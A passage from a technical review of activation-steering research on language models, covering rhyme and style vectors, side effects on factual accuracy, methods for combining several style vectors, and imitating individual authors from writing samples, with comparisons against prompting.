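Activations may still contain usable information about rhyme, even though the rhyme vector failed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet and added a vector at a single token near the end of that line, usually in the last word. The vector was 1.5 times the difference between the mean activations for lines with one rhyme and lines with another.

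In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing". Without steering, Gemma 2 9B wrote a second line ending in "sing". When steered with a vector towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The vector also changed the words before the rhyme, so the line led naturally to its new ending.

Maar and colleagues tested ten families of rhymes on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced a correct one. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a separate paper, replicates the effect of steering the last word in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

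These vectors change which rhyme the model uses in a couplet that the prompt has already set up to rhyme. Rhyme in general is harder to produce with a single vector, because the vector has to make the model start rhyming and then choose a different sound for each pair of lines. Constant steering towards "light" would presumably push every line towards the same ending. The contrast suggests that the difficulty comes partly from applying the same vector at every token, though no one has tested a general rhyme vector that acts only at the ends of lines.

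### From short questions to emails and summaries

Subbiah and colleagues also tested whether the styles carried over to the tasks in PLUME itself, using the same vectors and strengths as for the short questions. The models summarised texts such as news articles, forum posts and film reviews, and wrote emails based on other documents.

Many styles became weaker, more so in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and headers transferred especially badly on both models. One explanation the researchers offer is that summaries are usually impersonal, so a distinctive voice is less natural in them. Another is that the vectors capture something about answering short questions as well as the style, much as the vector made from restaurant reviews captured food as well as positive sentiment.

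Tweet style became considerably stronger on both models, probably because a tweet is already a kind of summary, while an answer to an everyday question tends to be long. A style that seemed almost impossible to steer in the first test may only have needed a more suitable task.

The size of these changes is uncertain because the judge changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2. A style could seem to weaken only because GPT-4o scored it more strictly.

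Poor transfer counts against steering under meaning (b), because a vector that works only on questions like those it came from doesn't hold a style across many inputs. An instruction such as "use headers" would probably transfer better, since it isn't specific to any task, but the study didn't test one. Subbiah and colleagues also found that styles weaken when several vectors are applied at once.

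### Capital letters in the two surveys

The surveys seem to disagree about capital letters, which were a typical failure in the 50-behaviour survey but among the best styles on both models in the 36-preference survey. One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also used in the 50-behaviour survey.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the researchers asked for different things. Subbiah and colleagues define their preference as capitalising some words for emphasis, so one or two capitalised words anywhere in the text may satisfy the judge. Bas and Novak call capital letters a complex structural constraint, which suggests that they wanted capitals throughout. To write everything in capitals, a model must choose an unusual form of every word, and a single lapse breaks the rule.

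The standards also differ. Bas and Novak compare the vector with a prompt, and a model can easily follow a prompt asking for capitals. Subbiah and colleagues compare it with 35 other vectors, so the same vector could rank near the top among those vectors and still do worse than a prompt.

The tuning may contribute too. Subbiah and colleagues chose between two layers and adjusted the strength in steps of 0.1, while Bas and Novak used one layer and whole-number strengths. Finding out how much each difference matters would require testing both definitions with the same procedure. Until then, "capital letters" is too vague a label for a list of steerable or unsteerable styles.

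### Where the vector comes from

Steering toward a style can also fail because researchers recorded the wrong activations. Ye and colleagues tested this on 20 targets in three models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Seven of the targets were emotions and styles, such as flattery, rhetorical questions and heavy use of emojis, and the rest were topics, refusals and nonsense. They varied which text the model read and which tokens' activations they recorded, but otherwise built and applied the vectors in the same ways.

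An answer counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. The table gives success rates at the best layers and strength for each combination. The middle column averages over all the targets, three models and several ways of computing a vector. The last column covers only the seven emotions and styles, with difference-of-means vectors on Gemma.

| Text and activations | All targets | Emotions and styles |
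|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, last token | 0.476 | 0.934 |
| Instruction, question and answer, average of all tokens | 0.426 | 0.969 |
| Answer only, average of all tokens | 0.198 | 0.670 |

Finished answers without their instructions gave the weakest vectors, even though they most obviously contain the style. Ye and colleagues argue that the useful activations are those in which the model is about to produce the target. After an instruction to use emojis, the last token before the answer reflects what the model is about to write, while tokens in a finished answer mostly reflect text already written.

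They tested this by estimating a direction for "about to produce the target" and removing it from vectors made from instructions and answers. This lowered the success rate on Gemma from 0.521 to 0.305. Vectors averaged over an answer still work to some extent, because a model partway through a cheerful answer is also about to produce more cheerful text.

The answer-only recipe is the closest to the one Konen and colleagues used, which drew on existing texts, so their vectors and those in the human ratings may understate what steering can do. The same problem is less likely to explain the failures in the two large surveys, because Bas and Novak recorded activations from prompts that ask for the behaviour, and Subbiah and colleagues used answers that the model had produced under an instruction.

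Ye and colleagues improved averaged vectors by changing what they subtracted. They gave the model an instruction, three examples, a new question and the first words of an answer, and took the activation just before the target would appear. They then subtracted the activation for the same question and unfinished answer alone, which leaves the effect of the instruction and examples. The success rate was higher than when they subtracted ordinary neutral examples, rising from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen.

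The exact figures depend heavily on the judge. With a larger model as judge, the success rate of answer-only vectors on Gemma rose from 0.281 to 0.685, but the order of the methods stayed broadly the same, with these vectors still last. Recording activations before the answer also kept its advantage when the researchers chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another.

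Poor extraction can therefore explain why a vector for an emotion or a simple style is weaker than it could be. It is unknown whether better extraction would make vectors work for rhyme, screenplays or public figures, because none of these was among the study's 20 targets. The study also has no prompting baseline, so even its best vectors may only match the effect of putting the instruction used to extract them in a prompt.

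### Side effects of a creative-writing vector

A vector that produces the right style can also change a model's other behavior. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* that a vector for creative writing made models worse at answering factual questions.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote short stories containing three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". One prompt asked for an original story and ruled out the obvious plot, in this example a visit to a petrol station. The other asked for a straightforward story. The creativity vector was the difference between the mean activations for the original and the straightforward stories, across 50 sets of words.

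The researchers measured creativity with a surprise score, which rises when consecutive sentences differ more in meaning. They measured accuracy with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Adding the vector at strength 2 lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.0% in one model and from 45.0% to 33.8% in the other. Subtracting it at the same strength raised accuracy to 54.2% and 50.0%.

The gain in creativity was less clear. At strength 2, the surprise score rose only from 0.051 to 0.057 in one model and from 0.079 to 0.083 in the other, and at strength 1.5 it was below the unsteered score in both. The gain was larger for Llama in a test of unusual uses for everyday objects, where the score rose from 19.29 to 28.57.

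To see why accuracy fell, Glazer and colleagues made a hallucination vector from the difference between wrong and right answers to factual questions. Its cosine similarity to the creativity vector (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, so each step towards creativity is also about 0.7 of a step towards wrong answers. A vector for positive sentiment showed no such alignment with either vector.

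This may make sense for fiction, where writers are supposed to invent things. The researchers also disabled small parts of each model that contribute to creative writing. Several of these changes improved factual accuracy much more than disabling random parts did, which suggests that creative writing and factual accuracy depend on some of the same parts.

Part of the accuracy loss under steering could come from the scoring. The test asks for a single word or phrase and accepts only exact matches, so a correct answer in unusual wording counts as an error. Glazer and colleagues checked answer length when they disabled parts of the models, but report no such check for steering.

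Konen and colleagues considered it an advantage that their vectors hardly changed the tone of factual answers. The creativity result shows that checking tone is not enough, because a vector can leave a short answer sounding the same but make it more likely to be wrong. Such errors matter much more in a vivid history essay than in a fairy tale. A prompt for vivid writing might have the same side effect, because the vector came from the difference between two prompts. The researchers didn't measure accuracy with the creative instruction in the prompt, so the loss of accuracy may come more from creative writing in these models than from steering.

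## Experiments that add several style vectors at once

Most recognisable styles combine several qualities. A newspaper column might be brief, dry and slightly old-fashioned, but a single vector usually captures only one of these. Researchers can add together a vector for each quality, but the vectors weaken one another's effects, a problem called interference. Adding vectors successfully would fit the hypothesis of Turner and colleagues that steering can combine abilities that never occur together in training texts.

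### How two vectors interfere

Suppose again that a model's activations consist of only two numbers. Adding the vector v₁ = (1, 0) makes the text more formal, and adding v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) makes it funnier. Both vectors have length 1, and they point partly in opposite directions because jokes tend to be informal.

The projection of an added vector on v₁ or v₂ measures how far it moves the activation towards that trait. It is the sum of the products of the matching entries. Adding v₁ alone moves the activation by 1 towards formality and by 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6 towards humour, so making the text more formal also makes it less funny. The table shows the results for different combinations.

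| Added vector | Formality | Humour | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ alone: (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| v₂ alone: (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum: (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Mean: (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| v₁ + orthogonalised v₂: (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.04 | 1.28 |
| 2.5 × sum: (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |

Adding the vectors gives each trait 40% of the push it would get alone, and averaging them gives it 20%. Orthogonalising removes the part of v₂ that lies along v₁, which leaves (0, 0.8). Adding this to v₁ restores the full push towards formality but leaves almost none towards humour, so the two traits still conflict.

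A higher strength can restore both traits. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c, their sum needs a strength of 1/(1 + c), which is 2.5 here. But restoring both traits this way risks incoherent text, because the combined vector is then more than twice as long as either original, and long vectors tend to reduce coherence.

Real tone vectors conflict to a similar degree. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones had a similarity of 0.46, so adding them together would push each trait about one and a half times as hard as intended. The same pair of tones can conflict at one layer and agree at another.

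Vectors also differ in length. If v₁ were three times as long, the sum would be (2.4, 0.8), with a projection of −0.8 on humour, and the text would be less funny than without steering. Scaling every vector to the same length prevents this. Even perpendicular vectors of equal length pose a problem, because the sum of four is twice as long as each one, and their mean steers each trait only a quarter as strongly.

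### Two to four writing preferences

Subbiah and colleagues combined vectors from their set of 36 writing preferences. Starting from the layer and strength already chosen for each preference, they tried four ways of combining them:

- **Orthogonalised sum:** remove the overlap from one vector, then add both at their own strengths.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer, moving one of them by a layer if they share the same one.
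- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own strength and take the average.
- **Unit norm:** scale each vector to length 1, take the average and multiply it by one shared strength.

The table gives the results for two preferences combined on short questions. When the same preferences were applied separately, trait expression averaged about 76 on Qwen2.5-7B and 72 on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Qwen: trait expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait expression | Llama: coherence |
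|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression, and only the unit-norm versions kept coherence above 75. These results were likely, because the researchers had already tuned each vector for the strongest effect that kept coherence above 75, which left little room for a second vector.

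Unit norm probably keeps the text coherent mainly because it steers less. Subbiah and colleagues set its shared strength to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. With two preferences, each is therefore steered about as strongly as by a typical vector at strength 1, whereas the search for individual strengths went slightly above 5. On Qwen at layer 20, this weaker steering also produced the highest trait expression, presumably because incoherent text expresses no style well. However, the two preferences were expressed unevenly, at 63.0 and 49.7.

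We can learn little about orthogonalising itself from these results. When two preferences have different layers, the orthogonalised sum and the tuned mean both become the different-layers method, so the first three rows of the table partly describe the same experiment. Their trait expression scores are also so close that the differences could be due to chance.

The researchers tested larger sets, of up to four preferences meant to go together, on emails and summaries. Trait expression fell with each added vector under every method. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2, meaning the judge rated the preferences as absent or reversed. Some of this loss comes from the change of task, since many of the vectors were already weak on emails and summaries when used alone.

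Text steered with unit norm again stayed coherent, and it became more coherent as the researchers added preferences. This is because the formula averages the vectors but keeps the shared strength fixed, so with four preferences each gets half the push it gets with two. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength as the number of preferences grows, which would mean retuning it for each number. Unit norm at layer 20 gave the best balance on Qwen, while the tuned mean did on Llama.

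### Adjusting the strength during generation

One way to make room for more vectors is to steer only when necessary. A model tends to continue in the style it started in, so later tokens may need less steering than earlier ones. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) tested this on Mistral 7B in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, using vectors for formality and the language of the answer. Language is a convenient test because software can easily identify it, though it is not style in this report's sense.

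Steering only the first token was not enough to change the language. When asked in English for two types of desert biome and steered towards Italian, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", and continued in English with "to the arid climate". Steering every token at the same strength produced Italian, but at strength 4 the answer was nonsense. Steadily reducing the strength over the answer kept most of the effect and made the text more fluent. The best strength depended on the property. Language steering remained fairly fluent at high strengths, while steering towards formal or informal text reduced fluency even at low strengths.

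Dynamic Activation Composition, a method from Scalena and colleagues, sets a separate strength for each property at each token. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a vector, and it steers strongly only where the vector makes a large difference. After "Due tipi di", for example, the model is likely to continue in Italian anyway, so the method can weaken the language vector and let the formality vector have more effect. Scalena and colleagues report strong control of all the steered properties with little loss of fluency. But they tested only one model, and the method sets each property's strength without accounting for how the other vectors have changed the activations.

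MAT-STEER, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a gate for each trait that sets the strength of its vector at every token. Training also pushes the vectors toward being perpendicular. Changing the set of traits requires retraining. Ghasemi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B, aiming to make answers briefer, more helpful and more coherent. Instead, the answers became slightly wordier, going from 2.71 to 2.89 on a scale of wordiness from 0 to 4, and coherence fell from 3.68 to 3.46 on a similar scale.

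Both results come from researchers who were promoting a competing method and may not have found the best settings. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) also had trouble tuning MAT-STEER and found that the second trait often had little visible effect. They caution that this doesn't show the method is ineffective in general.

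### Directions that depend on the activation

Gates change how far a vector moves an activation but leave its direction fixed. K-Steering, from *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025), calculates a new direction for each activation. It first trains a small neural network to recognise several tones from a model's activations. During generation, it moves the current activation along the gradient of the network's average score for the wanted tones, which is the direction that increases that score fastest.

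K-Steering depends on a non-linear classifier. A linear classifier scores each tone by multiplying the activation by a fixed list of weights, so the gradient of the average score would be the average of those lists, whatever the activation. K-Steering would then amount to adding the mean of several fixed vectors, which dilutes each one. A non-linear classifier can give different directions for a casual sentence and a technical one.

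To test combinations, Oozeer and colleagues created ToneBank, a set of 1,184 questions in 18 categories that can be answered in any of several tones, such as expert, cautious, casual, empathetic and concise. They compared K-Steering with averaging difference-of-means vectors on three models with three to seven billion parameters, and used a separate classifier to measure how much steering raised the probability of the wanted tones. With one tone, the increase was 0.17 to 0.46 for K-Steering, depending on the model, and 0.11 to 0.24 for the difference-of-means vectors. With three tones, the gains fell to 0.07 to 0.09 for K-Steering and 0 to 0.04 for the averaged vectors.

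This measure may favour K-Steering, because the method moves activations towards what one classifier recognises and a very similar classifier scores the result. An LLM judge, which read the text itself, rated K-Steering less favourably. For each model and number of tones, it rated the combination of tones on which the classifier had found the largest difference between the methods. With three tones, it preferred the averaged vectors on Llama and Mistral, but K-Steering on OLMo.

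ORBIT, a method from Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates activations, which changes their direction but not their length. It builds a subspace, a small set of directions that contains the vectors for all the wanted traits, and changes only the part of the activation inside it. For each token, ORBIT measures how far the activation points away from each trait, weights that trait's vector by the amount, and adds up the weighted vectors, ignoring any trait the activation already shows. It then rotates the part inside the subspace to point along the sum.

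In the earlier example, a token with the activation (−1, −2) has a projection of −1 on both formality and humour. The two traits get equal weight, so the target direction is that of v₁ + v₂ = (0.4, 0.8). Rotating the activation to this direction gives (1, 2), with a projection of +1 on both traits. Adding v₁ + v₂ instead would give (−0.6, −1.2), with a projection of −0.6 on both.

Rotation doesn't always remove the conflict. The activation (1, −1) is already formal, with projections of 1 on formality and −1.4 on humour. Only humour gets weight, so the rotation turns the activation all the way to v₂, giving about (−0.85, 1.13). Humour rises to 1.4, but formality drops to −0.85. ORBIT steers at every layer, so a later layer may restore some of the formality, perhaps by reducing humour.

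Ghasemi and colleagues tested five of the ToneBank tones on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the average gain over unsteered text across the three models.

| Tones at once | Summed vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.36 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | −0.08 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.17 | 0.48 |

ORBIT outperforms the other methods when steering toward one or two tones. With three, its average gain is barely larger than that of the summed vectors, which did slightly better on two of the three models. ORBIT still spreads the gain more evenly across tones. Even so, on Llama-3.2-3B, the worst-performing of the three tones lost about one point with either method. K-Steering did much worse in these tests than in the K-Steering paper, possibly because the settings differed.

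Part of the decline may come from the judge. The average score of unsteered text rises from about 3.9 for one tone to 5.2 for three, even though every tone appears equally often in each row of the table. This suggests that the judge gives higher scores when it rates several tones together, which leaves less room for steering to improve the score.

On Llama-3.1-8B, ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, again ahead of the other methods. The paper gives no unsteered score for these combinations, but unsteered text scored 5.16 with three tones. If the unsteered score stayed near that level, ORBIT did not improve on it.

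ORBIT's effect depends heavily on whether the tones are compatible. Steering Llama-3.2-3B to be both concise and expert raised concision from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69. Steering the same model to be more casual and less expert raised casualness from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered expertise from 7.31 to 1.41. These two changes reinforce each other, since plain, chatty language already sounds less expert. The gains were small for the harder combinations, which are the ones that would make steering useful for building an unusual style.

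### Comparisons with a prompt that lists every trait

None of the tests on writing preferences or ToneBank tones compares the combined vectors with a prompt that asks for the same traits. Scalena and colleagues use prompts as a reference, but these contain examples of a property rather than a list of everything the answer should do. Two papers from autumn 2026 do make this comparison, but neither combines several styles. Each of their combinations includes a language, at most one aspect of style or length, and sometimes a safety property.

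*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) combined a language vector with a concision vector, adding each at the layer where it worked well alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layer 6 for language and layer 14 for concision. For the prompt, the researchers tried three wordings of each request and combined the best ones, as in "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." They scored the answers for language, relevance and how much shorter they were than unsteered answers.

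Steering's average score was generally lower than the prompt's on all four models (8 to 70 billion parameters), and its results varied more between target languages. One steered answer that the paper presents as a success explains vaccination in broken German, with "Kein Infektion" instead of "Keine Infektion". A score based on language, relevance and length can miss such errors, so the real gap in quality may be larger.

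Kang and colleagues suggest that the two vectors combine unreliably because they overlap slightly in later layers. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the overlap is small and positive, and in the two-dimensional example a positive overlap strengthens both traits. The vectors might interfere in another way, since the language vector changes the activations that reach layer 14 before the concision vector is added.

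Gurgurov and colleagues designed their method to deal with this kind of interaction. They add a fixed direction for each trait at every layer, with a gate that sets its strength from the current activation h:

strength = w·h + b.

This resembles the probe in *Steer Like the LLM*, but the strength can be negative, so a gate can steer against its own trait when the combination requires it. The researchers first trained each gate alone, then trained the gates for a combination together, with all the vectors active, so that each gate could adjust to changes in the others. Joint training made the gates act more strongly at the same time and more often with opposite signs, which is evidence that they had learned to compensate for one another.

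The prompt put both requests in one sentence, such as "Respond in German, humorously." The questions and the requested answers each covered nine languages. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 that combine language, style and relevance, averaged over the nine target languages.

| Model and style | Constant strength | Jointly trained gates | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, humorous | 25.3 | 80.2 | 70.4 |
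| Llama-3.1-8B, formal | 62.0 | 97.9 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, informal | 21.2 | 19.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, humorous | 21.7 | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, formal | 80.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, informal | 29.0 | 30.5 | 40.8 |

The gates do much better than constant steering for humour on both models, but they beat the prompt only for humorous and formal text on the larger Llama. Much of that lead arises because, with the prompt, this model often failed to answer in English as requested when the question was in another language. Its combined scores for English were below 30. Without English, the gates' lead shrinks from about 10 points to 4 on humour and from 13 to 5 on formality. On the smaller Llama, the prompt stays ahead with or without English.

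On Qwen-2.5-3B, another small model, the result for informal text was reversed, with the gates scoring 62.2 and the prompt 48.3. The prompt led on humour, 79.5 to 75.8. Neither method is consistently better at combining a language with a style. The gates beat prompting on the paper's overall average, but more than half of the behaviours in that average concern safety, including toxic answers that models often refuse to write when asked.

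The comparison also gives steering some advantages. The researchers trained the gates on sample answers from a larger, 30-billion-parameter model and tuned the training settings. The prompt had one fixed phrase per trait and no examples. Adding a few of the same sample answers to the prompt might have helped with humour or informality.

On Llama-3.2-3B, adding a target language lowered the prompt's humour score only from 80.8 to 79.5, but lowered constant steering's from 52.6 to 21.7. The combined score also requires the right language, so steering's drop isn't purely a loss of humour, but it is much larger than the prompt's. The directions in these experiments are nearly perpendicular on average, so they can't cancel the way v₁ and v₂ do. More likely, each vector disturbs the activations that the others act on, and the disturbances add up over the layers.

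We don't yet know whether a prompt would keep this advantage with four or five styles at once, which is closer to what a distinctive voice needs. Subbiah and colleagues' sets of four preferences would make a good test. A researcher could list all four preferences from a set in one prompt, have the same models write the same emails and summaries, and compare the scores with those of the combined vectors.

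## Experiments in imitating an author from samples

An individual author's style combines vocabulary, rhythm, punctuation, perspective and other features. A user can ask for humorous or formal prose, but there is usually no name for an individual's style, such as the way a particular stranger writes forum posts. If steering can produce any style that prompts can't, an author's style is probably the best candidate.

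A prompt can describe an author's style, but a description such as "casual, terse and sarcastic" fits thousands of people. It can also include samples of the author's writing, but the model then has to separate the author's habits from the subjects of the samples, and it may simply copy phrases. A steering vector made from the same samples needs no description. The model also can't copy from the samples through attention, because they aren't in the prompt when it writes, although the vector may still carry some of their content.

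Researchers mostly run these tests on ordinary people, whose writing is hard for models to imitate. Famous authors are a poor test because models were trained on their work and can reproduce some of their style from the name alone. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested leading models on more than 400 everyday authors, giving each model a few samples and a summary of what to write. The models partly imitated the authors' style in news and email but did poorly on blogs and forums.

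### One vector for each author

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces StyleVector, a method that represents each author's style as a single vector. It starts with texts the author wrote in response to known inputs, such as headlines for news articles. GPT-3.5 writes a neutral text for each input. The researchers record the activation at the last token of each text, subtract the neutral activation from the author's, and average the differences. They then add the resulting vector to the activations at one layer of Llama-2-7B for every token it generates.

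Both headlines are about the same article, so the subtraction removes most of the topic. The resulting vector includes the author's habits, but also the general difference between human writing and GPT-3.5's, which is much the same for every author. A simple classifier distinguished the authors' texts from the neutral ones at every layer, but it might have done so even if all the authors wrote alike. Testing each author's vector on the other authors would show how much of the effect is specific to one author.

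Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks of personalised writing, LaMP for short texts and LongLaMP for longer ones. For comparison, they retrieved the two most relevant texts from the author's history and put them in the prompt. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how many words an output shares, in the same order, with what the author wrote. For the comparison, it shows the scores from the better of two retrieval methods.

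| Task | Not personalised | Two retrieved examples | Style vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.283 |

Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 0.2% to 25.8% over the model without personalisation. Their method beats the best competing method on each task, which was sometimes a fine-tuned adapter, by 0.2% to 24.2%. Most of the gains are small, and only those for titles and tweets reach 10%.

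The examples in the prompt helped little, and on three of the six tasks they made the output less like the author's text. This is stronger evidence against these particular prompts than against prompting in general. The retrieval methods chose examples by topic, and two texts may show little of a person's style, while the vector was built from the person's whole history. Llama 2, from 2023, may also have been poor at learning from examples, as the first version of Gemini 1.5 was.

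Word overlap is also a poor measure of style. One author in the benchmark likes headlines with a colon followed by advice to parents. For an article about teenagers online, this author wrote "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe". The unpersonalised model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", which has seven words and shares only "for" with the real headline. Its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 1 / (7 + 10), or about 0.12. "Internet Dangers: What Parents Need to Know" would suit the author far better, but it would get the same score because it also has seven words and shares only "to".

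The steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents", which has the colon and the advice. StyleVector also saves storage, since a vector takes up about 1/1,700 as much space as a fine-tuned adapter for the same person.

### Separate vectors for habits and situations

The same person may write stiffly to an employer and loosely on a forum, and a single average mixes the two styles. In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this with GLASS, which adds two vectors at different layers. One is a global vector that represents the author's general habits. The other is a local vector for the type of task. GLASS groups the author's past tasks by their wording, makes a local vector for each group, and adds the one from the group most similar to the new request.

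GLASS uses a sparse autoencoder to build the global vector. It converts the activations for the author's texts into lists of features, averages the lists and converts the average back into an activation. GLASS subtracts nothing, so this vector could easily contain content as well as style, but Chen and colleagues argue that the conversion removes much of the content. In one test on paper titles, the converted average scored 0.406 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.383 for a plain average of the same activations. For the local vector, GLASS compares the model's activations when the prompt contains helpful examples by the same author with its activations when the examples are by other people.

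ROUGE-L for paper titles was 0.388 without personalisation, 0.390 with only the local vector, 0.410 with only the global vector, and 0.430 with both. The local vector therefore helped only when combined with the global one.

GPT-5 also rated how well the outputs matched each author, on a scale from 1 (generic) to 5 (strongly personal). GLASS scored 1.99 to 2.16 on the four tasks, about 0.14 more than StyleVector on each. Prompting with retrieved examples scored 1.29 to 1.49. Steering did better than prompting, but GPT-5 rated even the best method's writing as mostly generic.

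The prompts in this comparison seem not to have worked properly. Adding five of an author's titles to the prompt lowered ROUGE-L on new titles from 0.388 to 0.138. A model that has just seen five titles should be able to write another, so the score may have dropped because the model added other text after the title. GLASS improves on StyleVector, but outperforming these prompts is little evidence that steering works better than a good prompt.

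### Style embeddings as a measure

Later experiments replace word overlap with style embeddings, which can detect a shared style even when the wording differs. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and texts in similar styles should get similar vectors. Researchers score an imitation by the cosine similarity between the vectors for the output and the author's samples.

The result depends on what the embedding model learned to treat as similar. LUAR learned to place texts by the same author close together. People tend to return to the same subjects, so topic can help LUAR match texts by the same author. StyleCAV learned from pairs of texts by the same author on different topics. StyleDistance learned from artificial near-paraphrases that differ in style.

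*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 embedding models on 96 datasets and found that none was best overall. LUAR was the best at finding other texts by the same author, scoring up to 78 out of 100, while StyleDistance scored 50 and StyleCAV 46. But on a task of matching texts by style, sometimes with a misleading text on the same topic, StyleDistance scored 44, StyleCAV 34 and LUAR about 20.

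Content can account for much of an apparent match to an author's style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of 203 researchers wrote an abstract. It was right for 53.2% of real abstracts and for 31.0% of abstracts that Qwen3-4B wrote from outlines of the papers, with no information about the author. An imitation that scores 35% has therefore achieved very little, even though random guessing would score only 0.5%.

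The same paper suggests that samples in a prompt can contain enough information for a good imitation. The researchers fine-tuned one adapter on all the authors' abstracts, training the model to use three examples in its prompt. The classifier then recognised the intended author 49.8% of the time, close to its rate for real abstracts. But the model had been trained on these authors' work and may have memorised some of their habits. Popp and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made the writing less fluent.

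### A vector for each aspect of style

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to build an author's style from several vectors. Its three-stage method, A3S, is meant to rewrite one person's text in another's style without changing its meaning.

**Opposite rewrites.** The model rewrites the author's samples to reverse one aspect of the style and leave everything else alone. If the samples are angry, the rewrite for tone should be calm, and if they are in the first person, the rewrite for perspective should be in the third. The model makes four rewrites for each aspect. The vector for that aspect is

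(activation of the samples) − (average activation of the four rewrites).

The researchers tried seven aspects: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax, and surface features such as capitals and emojis. They kept tone, perspective, structure, and figurative language for the main experiments.

**Merging.** Averaging the vectors would let opposing entries cancel, so A3S gives each one a weight based on size and agreement:

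merged vector = sum over the aspects of (R + A) × (aspect vector).

For each entry in an aspect's vector, R is the size of that entry divided by the total size of the same entry across all aspects. A is a single number for each aspect, the cosine similarity between its vector and the combined vectors of the others.

Take two aspects with the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3). They are perpendicular, so A is zero and only size matters. The merged entries are

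- first entry: (3/7) × 3 + (4/7) × 4 = 25/7, or about 3.6
- second entry: (4/7) × 4 + (3/7) × (−3) = 7/7 = 1.

The plain average is (3.5, 0.5). Merging barely changes the entry where the aspects agree but doubles the entry where they conflict, because it gives more weight to the larger of the opposing numbers.

A3S searches for a separate steering strength for each input, because a strength that suits one text may ruin another. It generates an answer, rejects it if it loops or runs on without ending, and raises or lowers the strength in steps of 0.05. Among the acceptable strengths, it favours high ones but penalises those that move the model's word probabilities too far from normal. The search doesn't measure style, so it relies on the assumption that the strongest steering that still produces acceptable text is the best.

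On a development set of Reddit comments, a fixed strength of 0.5 gave Llama-3.2-3B a StyleCAV similarity of 0.409. The search raised this to 0.480 but lowered similarity in meaning to the source from 0.761 to 0.694.

### A shared backbone and conflicting residuals

Tran and colleagues compared the aspect vectors of 15 authors and found that each author's vectors all point in broadly similar directions. They call the shared direction an authorship backbone. After they removed it from each vector, the remainders (residuals) averaged 63% of the original length. About 60% of the pairs of residuals pointed in partly opposite directions, and the residuals for perspective and structure tended to oppose those for vocabulary and syntax.

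When the residual is 63% of a vector's length, the shared backbone is still longer, because the two are at right angles and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. For a vector of length 1, the backbone's length is √(1 − 0.63²), or about 0.78. The residual's share varies a lot, from 36% of the length for tone to 83% for structure and figurative language.

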